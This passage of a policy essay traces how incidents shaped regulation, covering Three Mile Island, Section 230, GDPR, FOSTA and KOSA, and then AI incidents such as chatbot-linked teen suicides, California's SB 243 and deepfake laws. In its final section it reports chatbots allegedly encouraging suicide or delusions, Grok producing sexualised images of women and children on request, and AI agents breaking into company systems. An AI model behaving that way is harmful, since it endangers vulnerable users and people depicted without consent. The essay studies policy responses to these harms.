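| 1973 | 42 | 0 | 1981 | 0 | 9 |
| 1974 | 28 | 9 | 1982 | 0 | 18 |
| 1975 | 4 | 13 | 1983 | 0 | 6 |
| 1976 | 3 | 1 | 1984 | 0 | 6 |
| 1977 | 4 | 10 | 1985 | 0 | 2 |
| 1978 | 2 | 13 | 1986 | 0 | 2 |

Reactor orders collapsed between 1973 and 1975. In the four years before the accident, utilities ordered 13 reactors and cancelled 37. Of the 124 cancellations up to 2003, 53 came before 1979. Hultman and Koomey (2013) report a similar share of cancellations before the accident, 40 percent, and argue that the industry already faced serious economic problems.

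Poberejsky and Gex (2024) argue that the accident halted the growth of the American fleet, and estimate that replacing fossil fuels with nuclear power could have avoided 2.3 million premature deaths. But the number of operable reactors rose from 69 at the end of 1979 to 112 in 1990, as utilities finished plants they had ordered earlier. The claim is more plausible if it means that orders would have recovered without the accident, but nobody can observe that. Cancellations rose from 37 in 1975–1978 to 48 in 1979–1982. The accident may have caused some of the increase, but interest rates were also high and forecasts of electricity demand were falling.

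The accident's effect on construction costs is even harder to isolate. Plants that were half built in 1979 had to meet new rules, which must have made them more expensive. But companies had often started building before they finished the design, which critics blamed for delays and overruns, and borrowing became expensive during the delays. Researchers still disagree about how much of the rise in costs came from regulation.

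### What happened at the plant

At about 4 a.m. on March 28, 1979, the pumps that sent water to the steam generators of Unit 2 stopped. The turbine and then the reactor shut down automatically, as designed. Pressure in the cooling system rose, and a relief valve opened to reduce it. The valve stuck open, but control room instruments indicated that it had closed. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, the staff did not know that cooling water was escaping as steam. No instrument showed the water level around the core, so the staff relied on the level in another tank. That level was high, and they cut back the emergency cooling water to keep the tank from overfilling. The core overheated, and about half of it melted.

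The containment building held, and the roughly two million people in the area received an average dose of about 1 millirem, compared with about 6 from a chest X-ray. President Carter appointed a commission to investigate the accident, led by John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College. The report of the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) included a projection of 0.7 additional cancer deaths among those two million people, about 325,000 of whom would die of cancer anyway. That average means there was a roughly 50 percent chance of no additional deaths. The commission found that the most serious health effect was severe but short-lived mental stress.

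### The Kemeny report and the new rules

The Kemeny commission thought that the equipment was good enough to have kept the event minor if people had not made mistakes, but it did not put all the blame on the operators. Their training was poor and their written procedures were confusing. More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and some key indicators were out of the operators' sight. Thirteen months before the accident, an engineer at the company that supplied the reactor had warned that operators elsewhere had wrongly turned off emergency cooling in a similar event. He asked for clear new instructions, but nobody issued them. The industry and the NRC had concentrated on the sudden break of a huge pipe and had neglected small failures that develop slowly.

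The NRC's response matched these findings fairly well. It tightened the training and licensing of operators, promoted simulators, had control rooms reassessed and set up an office to study malfunctions across all plants. It also expanded a programme from 1977 so that at least two of its inspectors worked full time at every plant. But it added many new rules, even though the commission had warned that there were already so many that people confused compliance with safety. Carter rejected the commission's plan to replace the agency's five commissioners with a single administrator, and instead gave their chairman more power.

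One of the rules adopted after the accident gave opponents of the Shoreham nuclear plant on Long Island a new way to block it. Each utility now needed a plan for evacuating everyone within ten miles of its plant, and the NRC could not force states to take part. Governor Mario Cuomo and other officials said evacuation around Shoreham was impossible, and New York refused to cooperate. Shoreham got its full licence in April 1989 but closed for good two months later.

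The companies also founded their own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The Nuclear Energy Institute's *Lessons From the 1979 Accident at Three Mile Island*, the industry's own account, describes INPO's purpose as excellence in training, management and operations. The companies had a commercial reason to police one another, because an accident at the worst plant could turn the public against all of them. INPO did not replace government inspection, though the companies may have hoped it would.

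### Why so little radiation changed so much

Three Mile Island was a focusing event in Birkland's sense, mainly because it revealed the possibility of much greater harm. For several days nobody could tell the public how bad the accident was. The NRC chairman feared that a hydrogen bubble in the reactor might explode, and about 144,000 people left the area before his staff worked out that there was too little oxygen for an explosion.

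The accident was also strong evidence about risk, even though it hurt almost nobody. A 1975 government study had put the chance of a core meltdown at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. By the end of 1978, American reactors had operated for roughly 540 reactor-years, counting the reactors operable each year. On the study's estimate, the chance of a meltdown in that time was under 3 percent. One partial meltdown gave people a good reason to trust the estimate less, though it did not prove it wrong. The NRC had already withdrawn its full endorsement of the study's summary in January 1979.

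Physical danger alone does not explain the reaction to Three Mile Island. In March 1975, a technician using a candle to look for air leaks set fire to cables at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. The fire burned for more than seven hours and nearly disabled one reactor's safety equipment. It drew attention to fire protection but did not lead to a mass evacuation or a presidential commission.

The public and policy reactions to Three Mile Island also had limits. In one survey, opponents of building more plants outnumbered supporters for the first time, but polls did not show that people wanted to close existing ones. The NRC resumed licensing within a year and granted full-power licences to more than 40 reactors over the following nine years. Ralph Nader, a critic of nuclear power, complained that the Kemeny report was so carefully worded that both parties praised it, while the industry was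 relieved that it did not call for a moratorium.

### Fukushima in Germany and elsewhere

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami led to three meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. Governments had much the same information about the accident but reacted very differently. Germany shut its oldest reactors within days. That summer its parliament voted by a large majority to close the rest by 2022, and the last three closed in April 2023. France and Britain kept their reactors running and planned new ones. In the United States, the NRC approved two new reactors in Georgia in February 2012, although its chairman voted against them because of Fukushima.

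The Fukushima disaster revived a German phase-out of nuclear power that had already been written into law and had the support of the Greens and many voters, though it did not show that German reactors were at risk from tsunamis. Germany had a strong anti-nuclear movement, and a coalition government of Social Democrats and Greens had agreed to the phase-out in 2000. Chancellor Angela Merkel's government had extended the reactors' lives only months before the disaster, against strong opposition, and faced an important state election two weeks after it. Her party lost that election to a coalition led by the Greens.

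France and Germany differed in their reliance on nuclear power as well as in their domestic politics. France got about three quarters of its electricity from reactors and Germany less than a quarter, so closing them would have cost France far more. Still, the comparison shows that an accident's severity is not enough to predict the policy that follows.

### Looser rules from 2024 to 2026

Pressure to relax American nuclear regulation goes back at least to the 1990s. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* blames a Republican Congress for an attack on safety rules in that decade. The recent changes began with support from both parties. The ADVANCE Act of 2024, which required the NRC to license reactors more efficiently, passed the Senate 88 to 2, and President Biden signed it. Many Democrats wanted nuclear power because it emits little carbon, and many Republicans wanted more domestic energy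 and feared Chinese and Russian competition. Reactor developers wanted quicker approval. Technology companies needed electricity for data centres. In September 2024, Microsoft agreed to buy 20 years of power from the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island so that its owner could reopen it.

President Trump went further in May 2025 with Executive Order 14300, which set deadlines for licensing decisions. Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs* reports that the order directs the NRC to refocus on encouraging new nuclear power. That brings back part of the double role that Congress ended in 1974. In July 2026 the NRC followed with a 553-page proposal to overhaul reactor licensing (Patel, 2026, *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*). In October it finished its first major reactor rule under the order, which lets companies use test data from reactors built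 for the Energy and War Departments. Applicants must still show that they meet the NRC's own requirements, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026).

Supporters of the current reforms can point to decades without another American meltdown, and to the Kemeny commission's warning about excessive rules. But the commission also blamed the accident partly on years of safe operation, which had turned a belief that reactors were safe enough into a conviction. Benson's data suggest that faster licensing may lead to more minor safety events. Reactors whose operating-licence reviews took 1 percent longer later reported about 0.4 percent fewer such events, after allowing for age, design and other differences. *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation*, by Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues, finds that the reforms have improved efficiency but warns that badly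 targeted changes could undermine public confidence.

In November 2026 the NRC also narrowed the work of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards. Seventy years earlier, the AEC had overridden the committee's doubts about the Detroit reactor. The committee will now concentrate on new designs and important safety questions. Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) reports that the committee's chairman supports the change, which the NRC says it made to help meet the deadlines in Trump's order.

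## Internet regulation: early protection for companies and slow responses to harm

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects American websites from most lawsuits over what their users post. Congress passed it in February 1996, when the industry was small, as the nuclear industry was when Congress capped its liability in 1957. The rest of the Act aimed to keep indecent material away from children, and the Supreme Court struck most of that down within a year and a half. Congress took up both parts in 1995, for quite different reasons.

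### The Prodigy ruling

In 1994 an anonymous user posted on the finance message board of Prodigy, an online service, accusing the brokerage Stratton Oakmont of fraud. Stratton sued Prodigy for libel. CompuServe, a rival service, had won a similar case in 1991 because it did not review messages before they appeared. But Prodigy removed some posts to keep its boards clean, and in May 1995 a New York court decided that this made it a publisher, liable for every message it failed to catch (Quartz, 2026).

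The decision had little legal weight. It came from a single trial court, and no higher court ruled on it because Stratton dropped the suit after Prodigy apologised, according to the Digital Media Law Project. But under the decision, a service that removed most libellous posts could lose a lawsuit over one it missed, while a service that removed none was fairly safe. Representative Chris Cox, a California Republican, called this a "perverse incentive". According to WJLTA's *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy Services* (2022), Cox saw a *Wall Street Journal* article about the case and asked Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, to work with him on a bill.

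In August 1995, the House voted 420 to 4 to adopt the proposal that became Section 230. The law protects websites from being treated as the publisher of what someone else writes, and from liability for removing material in good faith. It does not exempt them from federal criminal law or copyright law.

Online services wanted this protection and gained from it, so the case partly fits client politics. Cox (2020) describes the law as two legislators' correction of a bad ruling. Cox was by then a director of NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Google and Meta, which is a reason to check his account against the documents, but they mostly support it. Cox and Wyden introduced their bill five weeks after the ruling, and the congressional report on the final law named the Prodigy case as a decision the law was meant to overturn. Commercial interests and a good legal argument both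 favored the law, and almost nobody in Congress had a reason to object.

### The indecency rules and the Rimm study

In February 1995, Senator James Exon, a Nebraska Democrat, introduced the Communications Decency Act, which made it a crime to knowingly send or show indecent material to minors online. Exon showed colleagues a binder of pictures that an aide had printed from the internet, and on June 14 the Senate voted 84 to 16 to add the Act to a large telecommunications bill. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group that fought the Act, writes that fears about pornography and children were enough to pass it despite its vague wording.

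The most famous evidence for the Act appeared after that vote. *Time* magazine's cover story of July 3, 1995 described online pornography as "pervasive". The story relied mainly on a study by Marty Rimm, according to *The Latest Internet Showdown* (December, 1995). Rimm had done the work as an electrical engineering undergraduate, and 21stC's *Cyberporn study* says that publication in the *Georgetown Law Journal* gave the paper its credibility. Students edit that journal, and no expert in survey methods had reviewed the paper. Senator Charles Grassley, who had his own bill, praised the "remarkable study" in a Senate speech (*Cyberporn*, Congressional Record) and said that 83.5 percent of 900,000 images on the internet were pornographic.

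That number combined two unrelated findings. The 900,000 items came mostly from private bulletin boards that sold pornography to adults, and many were descriptions, not images. The 83.5 percent referred to pictures in certain discussion groups on Usenet, a part of the internet. According to R Street's *The 'cyberporn' scare of 1995, and the early Web's corrective power*, Mike Godwin, a lawyer at EFF, compared the method to surveying adult bookshops in Times Square and applying the results to Barnes & Noble. Figures in *Time*'s own article pointed to a much smaller share. Pornographic image files made up about 3 percent of Usenet messages, and Usenet made up about 11.5 percent of internet traffic. Multiplying the two gives roughly 0.3 percent.

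Donna Hoffman, a professor at Vanderbilt University, had raised serious doubts about Rimm's study before *Time* went to press, according to EFF's *TIME Magazine's Moral Mazes*, but the story did not mention them. Critics published detailed criticisms of the study on the internet within weeks. By August, CMC Magazine (1995) reported that Rimm had been removed from a list of witnesses.

The study cannot have put the subject on the agenda or won the Senate vote, because both came before it, but it may have helped the Act through its last stage. In December 1995, House negotiators chose Exon's "indecency" standard over a narrower one by 17 votes to 16. With a margin that small, alarm from the *Time* cover could have made the difference, though so could many other things. The debunking of the study did not stop the Act. Legislators who voted against it risked looking soft on pornography whatever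 the numbers were.

Hoffman mentions in *Declaration of Expert Witness Donna Hoffman* that she testified as an expert in the challenge to the Communications Decency Act. In June 1997 the Supreme Court struck down the Act's indecency rules because they were vague and suppressed speech that adults had a right to exchange. Fortune (2015) adds that the rules did not let parents decide what was acceptable for their own children. Section 230, which nobody had challenged, remained in force.

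### How Section 230 gained its defenders

Google, Facebook and YouTube did not exist in 1996, when Congress passed Section 230, so the companies that would gain most from the law had no part in passing it. They grew under it, and by the time Congress considered changing it, they were among the richest companies in the world. Political scientists call this process policy feedback. A law creates groups whose business or way of life depends on it, and those groups then defend it.

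In 1997 a federal appeals court held that Section 230 protected America Online even after a victim of false posts had notified the company. The ruling let companies build services around billions of messages that nobody had checked. The industry later made Section 230 harder to repeal by getting similar protection written into the trade agreement that replaced NAFTA, over the objections of House Speaker Nancy Pelosi.

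Section 230 also has defenders outside industry. Cox (2022), in *Section 230*, lists the American Civil Liberties Union, which credits the law with letting platforms carry critical speech without constant fear of lawsuits. It had also led the case against the indecency rules. Removing an early protection therefore takes something away from users as well as shareholders, and a reformer has to persuade both.

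### European privacy law and two disclosures

The European Commission proposed the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in January 2012, before the scandals that are sometimes said to have prompted it. The proposal came 17 months before Edward Snowden revealed the surveillance programmes of the US National Security Agency, and six years before newspapers reported that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users. The Commission said it proposed the regulation because the existing rules dated from 1995 and each country applied them differently.

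Snowden's disclosures changed the prospects of the EU's data protection bill and part of its text. In early 2013 the European Parliament was working through almost 4,000 amendments, many of which repeated company lobbyists' wording. After the disclosures in June, weakening the bill became embarrassing. The responsible committee approved a strong version that October, and the full Parliament approved it in March 2014 by 621 votes to 10. Agustín Rossi argues in *How the Snowden Revelations Saved the EU General Data Protection Regulation* (2018) that the bill might otherwise have failed or come out much weaker.

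A leaked 2011 draft of the GDPR restricted companies from handing Europeans' data to foreign courts and authorities. American officials lobbied against the restriction, and the Commission dropped it before publishing its proposal. The Snowden scandal led Parliament to restore it, and a milder form survives as Article 48.

The EU adopted the GDPR in April 2016. The Cambridge Analytica scandal, by contrast, broke in March 2018, two months before the regulation took effect and too late to change its text. It mainly changed how people saw the law. Britain fined Facebook £500,000, the maximum under the old rules. The GDPR allows fines of up to 4 percent of worldwide revenue, which for Facebook in 2017 would have been about $1.6 billion. The scandal had more influence in California, where campaigners were already collecting signatures for a ballot measure on privacy. Facebook stopped funding the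 opposition, and the legislature passed a privacy law in June 2018 to keep the measure off the ballot. Congress questioned Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, for two days but did not pass a general privacy law in the years that followed.

### The sex-trafficking exception

FOSTA, the Fight Online Sex Trafficking Act of 2018, was the first major exception to Section 230 that Congress made in response to a harm. The classified advertising site Backpage had carried advertisements for trafficked children. In 2016 a federal appeals court dismissed a suit by three victims because Section 230 protected the site. A Senate investigation then found that Backpage had edited advertisements to remove signs that the people in them were minors. FOSTA let victims sue and states prosecute in such cases, and made it a federal crime to run a website with the intent to promote prostitution.

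The technology industry fought the bill at first. Its main trade group accepted an amended version in November 2017, when Congress was also questioning the companies about Russian interference in the 2016 election. The bill passed the House 388 to 25 and the Senate 97 to 2, with Wyden voting against it. Supporters overcame a strong industry because they could point to identifiable victims, a documented failure of the law and a remedy that addressed it, much as the sulfanilamide deaths had led to the safety clause of 1938.

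The FBI used older criminal statutes, which Section 230 had never blocked, to seize Backpage five days before President Trump signed FOSTA, the 2018 law against online sex trafficking. In 2021 the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, found that prosecutors had used the new crime that FOSTA created in only one case, and that sites had moved abroad, which made it harder for police to gather evidence. Low use does not prove that the law failed, since the threat of prosecution may have deterred some sites. The law clearly deterred some legal activity, because Craigslist closed its whole personal advertisements section within days of the Senate vote.

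Sex workers said FOSTA had made them less safe because they could no longer screen clients online. In *Erased* (2020), Danielle Blunt and Ariel Wolf surveyed 98 people who did sex work online, and about a third reported more violence from clients. They recruited this small sample through sex workers' networks, so the survey shows that the problem existed but not how common it was. No comparable study shows how many people FOSTA saved from trafficking.

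### Molly Russell and the Online Safety Act

Molly Russell, a 14-year-old from London, died in November 2017 after seeing large amounts of material about self-harm and suicide online. Her death became widely known in January 2019, when her father spoke to the BBC. The British government published its plan for a new regulator three months later. It had already promised a law in May 2018, but the publicity made that promise harder to abandon.

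The bill did not become law until October 2023, partly because Britain had four prime ministers while the government worked on it. In September 2022 a coroner found that online content had contributed to Molly's death "in a more than minimal way". Two months later the government removed duties about legal but harmful content for adults, which some Conservatives had attacked as censorship. It kept and strengthened the duties to protect children. Bereaved parents also won a clause that helps coroners get data from companies about a dead child's online activity. Molly's family had waited years for such data.

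Harm thus shaped the Online Safety Act's provisions on children, while a dispute within the governing party led to the removal of one on adults. Most of the duties to protect children took effect in July 2025, almost eight years after the death.

### From Haugen's documents to a stalled bill

In September 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* published internal Facebook research that Frances Haugen, a former product manager, had copied. According to one slide, Instagram made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls. The figure referred only to girls who already had such issues and relied on their own reports, so it did not measure how much harm Instagram caused. But the research showed that the company had evidence of a problem it had played down in public.

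Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, introduced the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) in February 2022. Its central provision is a "duty of care", which would require platforms to take reasonable steps to prevent harms such as eating disorders, depression and anxiety in minors. The Senate passed the bill in July 2024 by 91 votes to 3. Wyden voted against it, along with the Republicans Rand Paul and Mike Lee. House leaders never held a vote on the bill, and it expired at the end of that Congress.

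The House wrote its own version, the KIDS Act, without the duty of care. Platforms would need only "reasonable policies" on a shorter list of harms, such as sexual exploitation and drug sales, and would have to offer parental controls, including for AI chatbots. The House passed it on June 29, 2026 by 267 votes to 117, as Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026) reports. Hagen's *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act* (2026) reports that the Senate Commerce Committee approved KOSA unanimously in August. Shortly before the October recess, Blumenthal asked the full Senate to pass KOSA by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block, and Paul objected. Roll Call's *Houchin looks to push kids social media ban in lame duck* (2026) says that members of both chambers won't compromise on the duty of care. By October 9, neither bill had become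 law.

### What lawsuits achieved in the meantime

Families and states had meanwhile sued the companies over product designs such as endless feeds, which was a way around Section 230 because that law covers what users post. In March 2026 a New Mexico jury found against Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. The next day, a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had harmed a child, according to Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026). Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict* reports that a judge later upheld the $6 million Los Angeles verdict. Meta appealed in July. The next trial did not take place because YouTube, TikTok and Snap settled and the teenage plaintiff then dropped his case against Meta (Constantin, 2026, *Meta avoids second social media addiction trial as teenage plaintiff drops case*).

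A much larger case ended on August 26, when Meta settled with nearly every state. It will pay at least $12.1 billion over ten years, and about $5 billion more if rivals adopt similar protections, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta agrees to pay up to $17.1 billion* (2026). Subject to court approval, Meta must also limit users under 18 to two hours a day and block overnight use unless a parent agrees. An independent auditor will check compliance, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). Thousands of suits by individuals and school districts continue.

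Haugen's documents therefore did lead to detailed restrictions, but through state prosecutors, not Congress. *Meta reaches landmark $18 billion settlement with states* (Ortutay, Chan and Huamani, 2026) traces the case to an investigation that followed the 2021 newspaper reports. It also reports that the last $5 billion or so depends on YouTube and TikTok introducing stricter limits and together paying the same amount. Meta argues that some measures, such as the overnight block, work better if every platform has them. That is plausible, because a teenager who cannot open Instagram can open TikTok. A company that had accepted such restrictions and payments would also have a commercial reason to want its rivals to face them.

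### Two readings of the delay

Many campaigners blame lobbying for the failure of KOSA. The Tech Oversight Project's *Meta Wants to Co-Opt KOSA to Get Out of Court* says that negotiators shut out parents whose children had died. Zuckerberg, by contrast, had access to the people who decide when bills get a vote. A photograph in Roll Call's *Kids online safety push clouded by House-Senate divide* (2026) shows him after a meeting in the Senate majority leader's office on March 26, the day after the Los Angeles verdict. The photograph doesn't show what he asked for or whether he got it.

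Meta dropped its opposition to KOSA in June after reports of a package deal, according to Fight for the Future, a campaign group that itself opposes the bill. The Nexus of Privacy's *KOSA, the KIDS Act, AI, Bad Internet Bills* quotes the group's account. Under the reported deal, the White House would combine KOSA with two measures Meta had lobbied for, one of them a federal override of state AI laws. Meta was apparently willing to accept KOSA's duty of care in exchange for those measures. But the industry as a whole was not blocking KOSA, since Microsoft, Apple, X, Snap and Pinterest already supported it.

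Others attribute the delay to weak evidence and free speech law. Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski, in *The association between adolescent well-being and digital technology use* (2019), analysed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents. Technology use explained at most 0.4 percent of the variation in well-being, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.06. Such surveys cannot show whether technology makes teenagers unhappy or unhappy teenagers use it more. *Social Media and Mental Health* (2022), by Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin, provides stronger evidence of causation. It uses Facebook's staggered opening to American colleges between 2004 and 2006 to compare students who had access with students who did not yet have it. Access worsened mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, about a fifth of the effect of losing a job. This effect is modest, but it is an average, which can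 conceal serious harm to a few people, and it was measured in college students using a much simpler version of Facebook than today's.

The uncertainty also matters legally. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors, partly because the studies showed only a correlation with aggression. A duty to prevent depression could meet the same objection if courts treat it as a restriction on speech. The Court has since become more willing to accept some child-protection rules, and in June 2025 it let Texas require age checks on pornography sites. KOSA covers far more lawful speech than the Texas law, though its supporters say it regulates design, not content.

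Removing the duty of care fits both readings, since the companies disliked it and courts might have struck it down. Other parts of the House bill are better evidence of which is right. The version that House Republicans advanced in March would have overridden stricter state laws and told platforms to consider technical feasibility when reducing harm. Both provisions would have helped companies, and neither protects anyone's speech. Democrats got them changed or removed in June. House leaders who cared mainly about free expression would probably also not have kept provisions that free speech groups strongly opposed. Joe Mullin of EFF argued in Techdirt that the bill would push services to check everyone's age and create new rules for private messages.

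The same companies lobbied in Britain, and the evidence on causation was no better there, yet Parliament imposed duties to protect children. Britain has no equivalent of the First Amendment, and a government with a majority controls the parliamentary timetable. This suggests that American law and the separate control of each chamber of Congress explain much of the delay in the United States, although lobbying may also work better where a bill can be stopped in more places.

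## AI incidents and the policies that followed them

Since 2024, teenagers have killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots, people have used AI to make sexual images of their classmates, and AI agents have broken into companies' computers. Some of these events led to binding laws within two years, while others led to a voluntary arrangement or to bills that never got a final vote. The table covers the main American cases. It measures the lag before a policy response from the time the incident became public, because legislators cannot respond to incidents they don't know about.

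| Incident | Policy response | Lag | Draft beforehand? | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual deepfakes of school pupils (autumn 2023) | Take It Down Act (May 2025) | About 18 months | Only related bills | Yes |
| Sewell Setzer's death (February 2024, public in October 2024) | California's SB 243 (October 2025) | 12 months | No | Yes |
| Adam Raine's death (April 2025, public in August 2025) | The same law | 7 weeks | Yes | Yes |
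| Grok's sexual images (December 2025 to January 2026) | Senate vote for a right to sue (January 2026) | Weeks | Yes | No, the House has not voted |
| Mythos's cyber abilities (April 2026) | Executive Order 14409 (June 2026) | 2 months | In part | Not on AI companies |
| Break-in at Hugging Face (July 2026) | No federal law by early December 2026 | None yet | Yes, several | No |

### Chatbot deaths and California's SB 243

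Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida, killed himself after months of conversations with a companion chatbot, a program that simulates a continuing relationship. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Google and Character.AI, the company that ran the chatbot. The companies settled in January 2026, so no court decided whether the chatbot had caused his death.

Steve Padilla, a Democratic state senator in California, introduced SB 243 in January 2025, three months after the lawsuit. In a statement printed in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 243 (Padilla)* (2025), he wrote that the Florida death had made the danger to children evident. Garcia testified for the bill at several hearings. The committee's staff also gave the recent suicides as the reason for a clause that would require operators to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, including a referral to a crisis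 line. Other clauses had a different origin. A limit on unpredictable rewards, for example, reflected campaigners' existing worry about addictive design in social media.

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicide. Padilla wrote to every member of the legislature about the case. Nine days after the case became public, amendments removed several of SB 243's main requirements. If harm had been shaping the text, the bill should have become stricter at this point. The table compares the spring version with the one described in the California Legislature's *SB 243 (Padilla and Becker)* (2025), an analysis written just before the final votes.

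| | Spring 2025 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that the chatbot is not human | For everyone, at the start and every three hours | At the start if users could be misled, and every three hours for known minors |
| Checks on compliance | Regular outside audits | Reports by the company itself |
| Unpredictable rewards | Reasonable steps to prevent them | No rule |
| Sexual content for minors | No rule | Reasonable measures to prevent it |
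| Exempt products | Customer service bots | Also smart speakers and video games |
| Users' right to sue | Yes | Yes |

TechNet, a trade association, led a coalition that wanted to narrow the bill's definition of "companion chatbot" and remove users' right to sue. The coalition got a somewhat narrower definition, but the right to sue stayed in the bill. The Tech Oversight Project withdrew its support, calling what was left little more than "value signaling".

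The new exemptions are narrow. The enacted law exempts a video game's chatbot only if it cannot discuss self-harm or sex, and a smart speaker only if it does not sustain a relationship with the user. A legislature that cared only about harm might have written the same exemptions. Dropping the audits is better evidence of the industry's influence because it is harder to justify on safety grounds.

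The Senate had passed an earlier version of the bill by 28 votes to 5. *First-in-the-Nation AI Chatbot Safeguards Signed into Law*, from the Office of Senator Steve Padilla, records that the amended bill passed the Assembly by 59 votes to 1 and the Senate by 33 to 3. The larger Senate majority could reflect the second death, the weaker text or both.

On October 13, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243 and vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, which would have kept companion chatbots from children unless the company could rule out certain harms. He feared that AB 1064 would amount to a total ban for minors. Supporters of both bills had relied on the same deaths, so the deaths explain why California legislated but not how strict the law was. Padilla wanted a stronger law. By mid-January 2026, when SB 243 had been in force for less than two weeks, the committee was considering *SB 300 (Padilla)* (2026),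 which would strengthen it.

### Fifty legislatures and the same deaths

Legislators in every state could read about Setzer and Raine, so the states offer a rough test of how often a well-known harm leads to law. A victim from the state was evidently neither necessary nor sufficient for passing a law on companion chatbots. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* notes that New York passed one before California did. Eichen and Leong (2026) counted eleven states with such laws by June 2026, including California and Colorado, where families had reported teenagers' deaths after chatbot use. The eleven did not include Florida, where Setzer lived, or Texas, where parents had sued after a chatbot allegedly encouraged their 17-year-old son to harm himself.

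Party control also explains little here. Republican Idaho and Nebraska acted within weeks of Democratic Oregon and Washington. According to MultiState's *AI Chatbot Regulation for Minors Gains Bipartisan Momentum in 2026* (2026), the Trump administration, which opposes most state AI laws, asked Congress not to override those that protect children from chatbots.

Most proposals still failed. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, counted nearly 100 state bills on chatbot safety. The campaign group Public Citizen lists bills, including those that failed, in *Protecting Children from Manipulative AI Chatbots*. In Nebraska, a bill to protect minors from what the group calls "extreme harms" passed in 2026, but bills on manipulative features and on child safety plans failed. Arizona's governor vetoed a bill on companion chatbots.

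The laws that passed are very similar. All of them require a protocol for suicidal users, according to MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026), and most exempt virtual assistants and chatbots inside video games. Companies have kept asking for such exemptions, as McQue reported in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (2026). But Colorado, Georgia, Iowa, New York and Rhode Island went further than California by requiring a reminder every three hours for all users, a provision California's legislators had deleted. In June 2026 New York's legislature voted unanimously to ban companion chatbots for minors, with fines of up to $25,000 per violation, as Tech Times' *New York Bans AI Companion Chatbots for Kids* (2026) reports.

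Ambrose regards much of this as the reflexive lawmaking that follows every new technology, and warns against moral panic. There is indeed better evidence that terrible cases occur than of how common they are. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million people. The estimate indicates how many suicidal people talk to the chatbot, but not whether it makes them more or less likely to die. Still, a crisis protocol costs little and makes sense for that many users, whether or not chatbots raise the suicide rate.

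Congress has been slower. Senators Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Brian Schatz, a Democrat, proposed parental controls in the CHATBOT Act (Axios, *Congress ramps up bipartisan AI efforts*, 2026). The House and Senate disagree on child-safety bills that include other chatbot rules for minors. None of these bills had become law by early December.

Lawsuits changed some products sooner than legislation did. Semafor's *Uncommon bonds* reports that OpenAI announced new safety features for teenagers after the Raine suit, possibly to ward off federal rules. Florida's attorney general then sued OpenAI in June 2026, and attorneys general from eight more states did so on October 14, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, October 2026). The states allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe when it was not, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions and either assisted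 suicide or failed to discourage it. OpenAI points to its protections for younger users. These suits rely mainly on existing law, so the attorneys general did not have to wait for new legislation. Axios' *Judges may shape AI safety before Congress does* (2026) suggests that court rulings could set standards in practice and increase the pressure on Congress to write its own.

### Sexual deepfakes before and after Grok

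In October 2023 a boy at a Texas high school used AI to turn ordinary photographs of 14-year-old Elliston Berry and her friends into nude images and shared them on Snapchat. A similar incident occurred at a New Jersey school that month. Berry's mother could not get the images removed until months later, when Senator Ted Cruz's office contacted Snapchat.

Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, introduced the Take It Down Act in June 2024. It made publishing intimate images of people without their consent a federal crime, whether the images are real or AI-made. It also gave platforms 48 hours to remove such images after a victim's request, which addressed the problem Berry had faced. The Senate passed the bill without objection, the House passed it by 409 votes to 2, and President Trump signed it on May 19, 2025.

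Harm prompted the bill and shaped its text, but other factors made it unusually easy to pass. Melania Trump campaigned for it. Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap supported it, and large platforms already had teams for removing such images. The main opposition came from free speech groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which warned that people would use false requests to get lawful material removed.

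The next big incident happened during the year that platforms had to prepare for the 48-hour rule. In late December 2025, users of X began asking Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress women, and in some cases children, in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in eleven days. X restricted the feature in mid-January.

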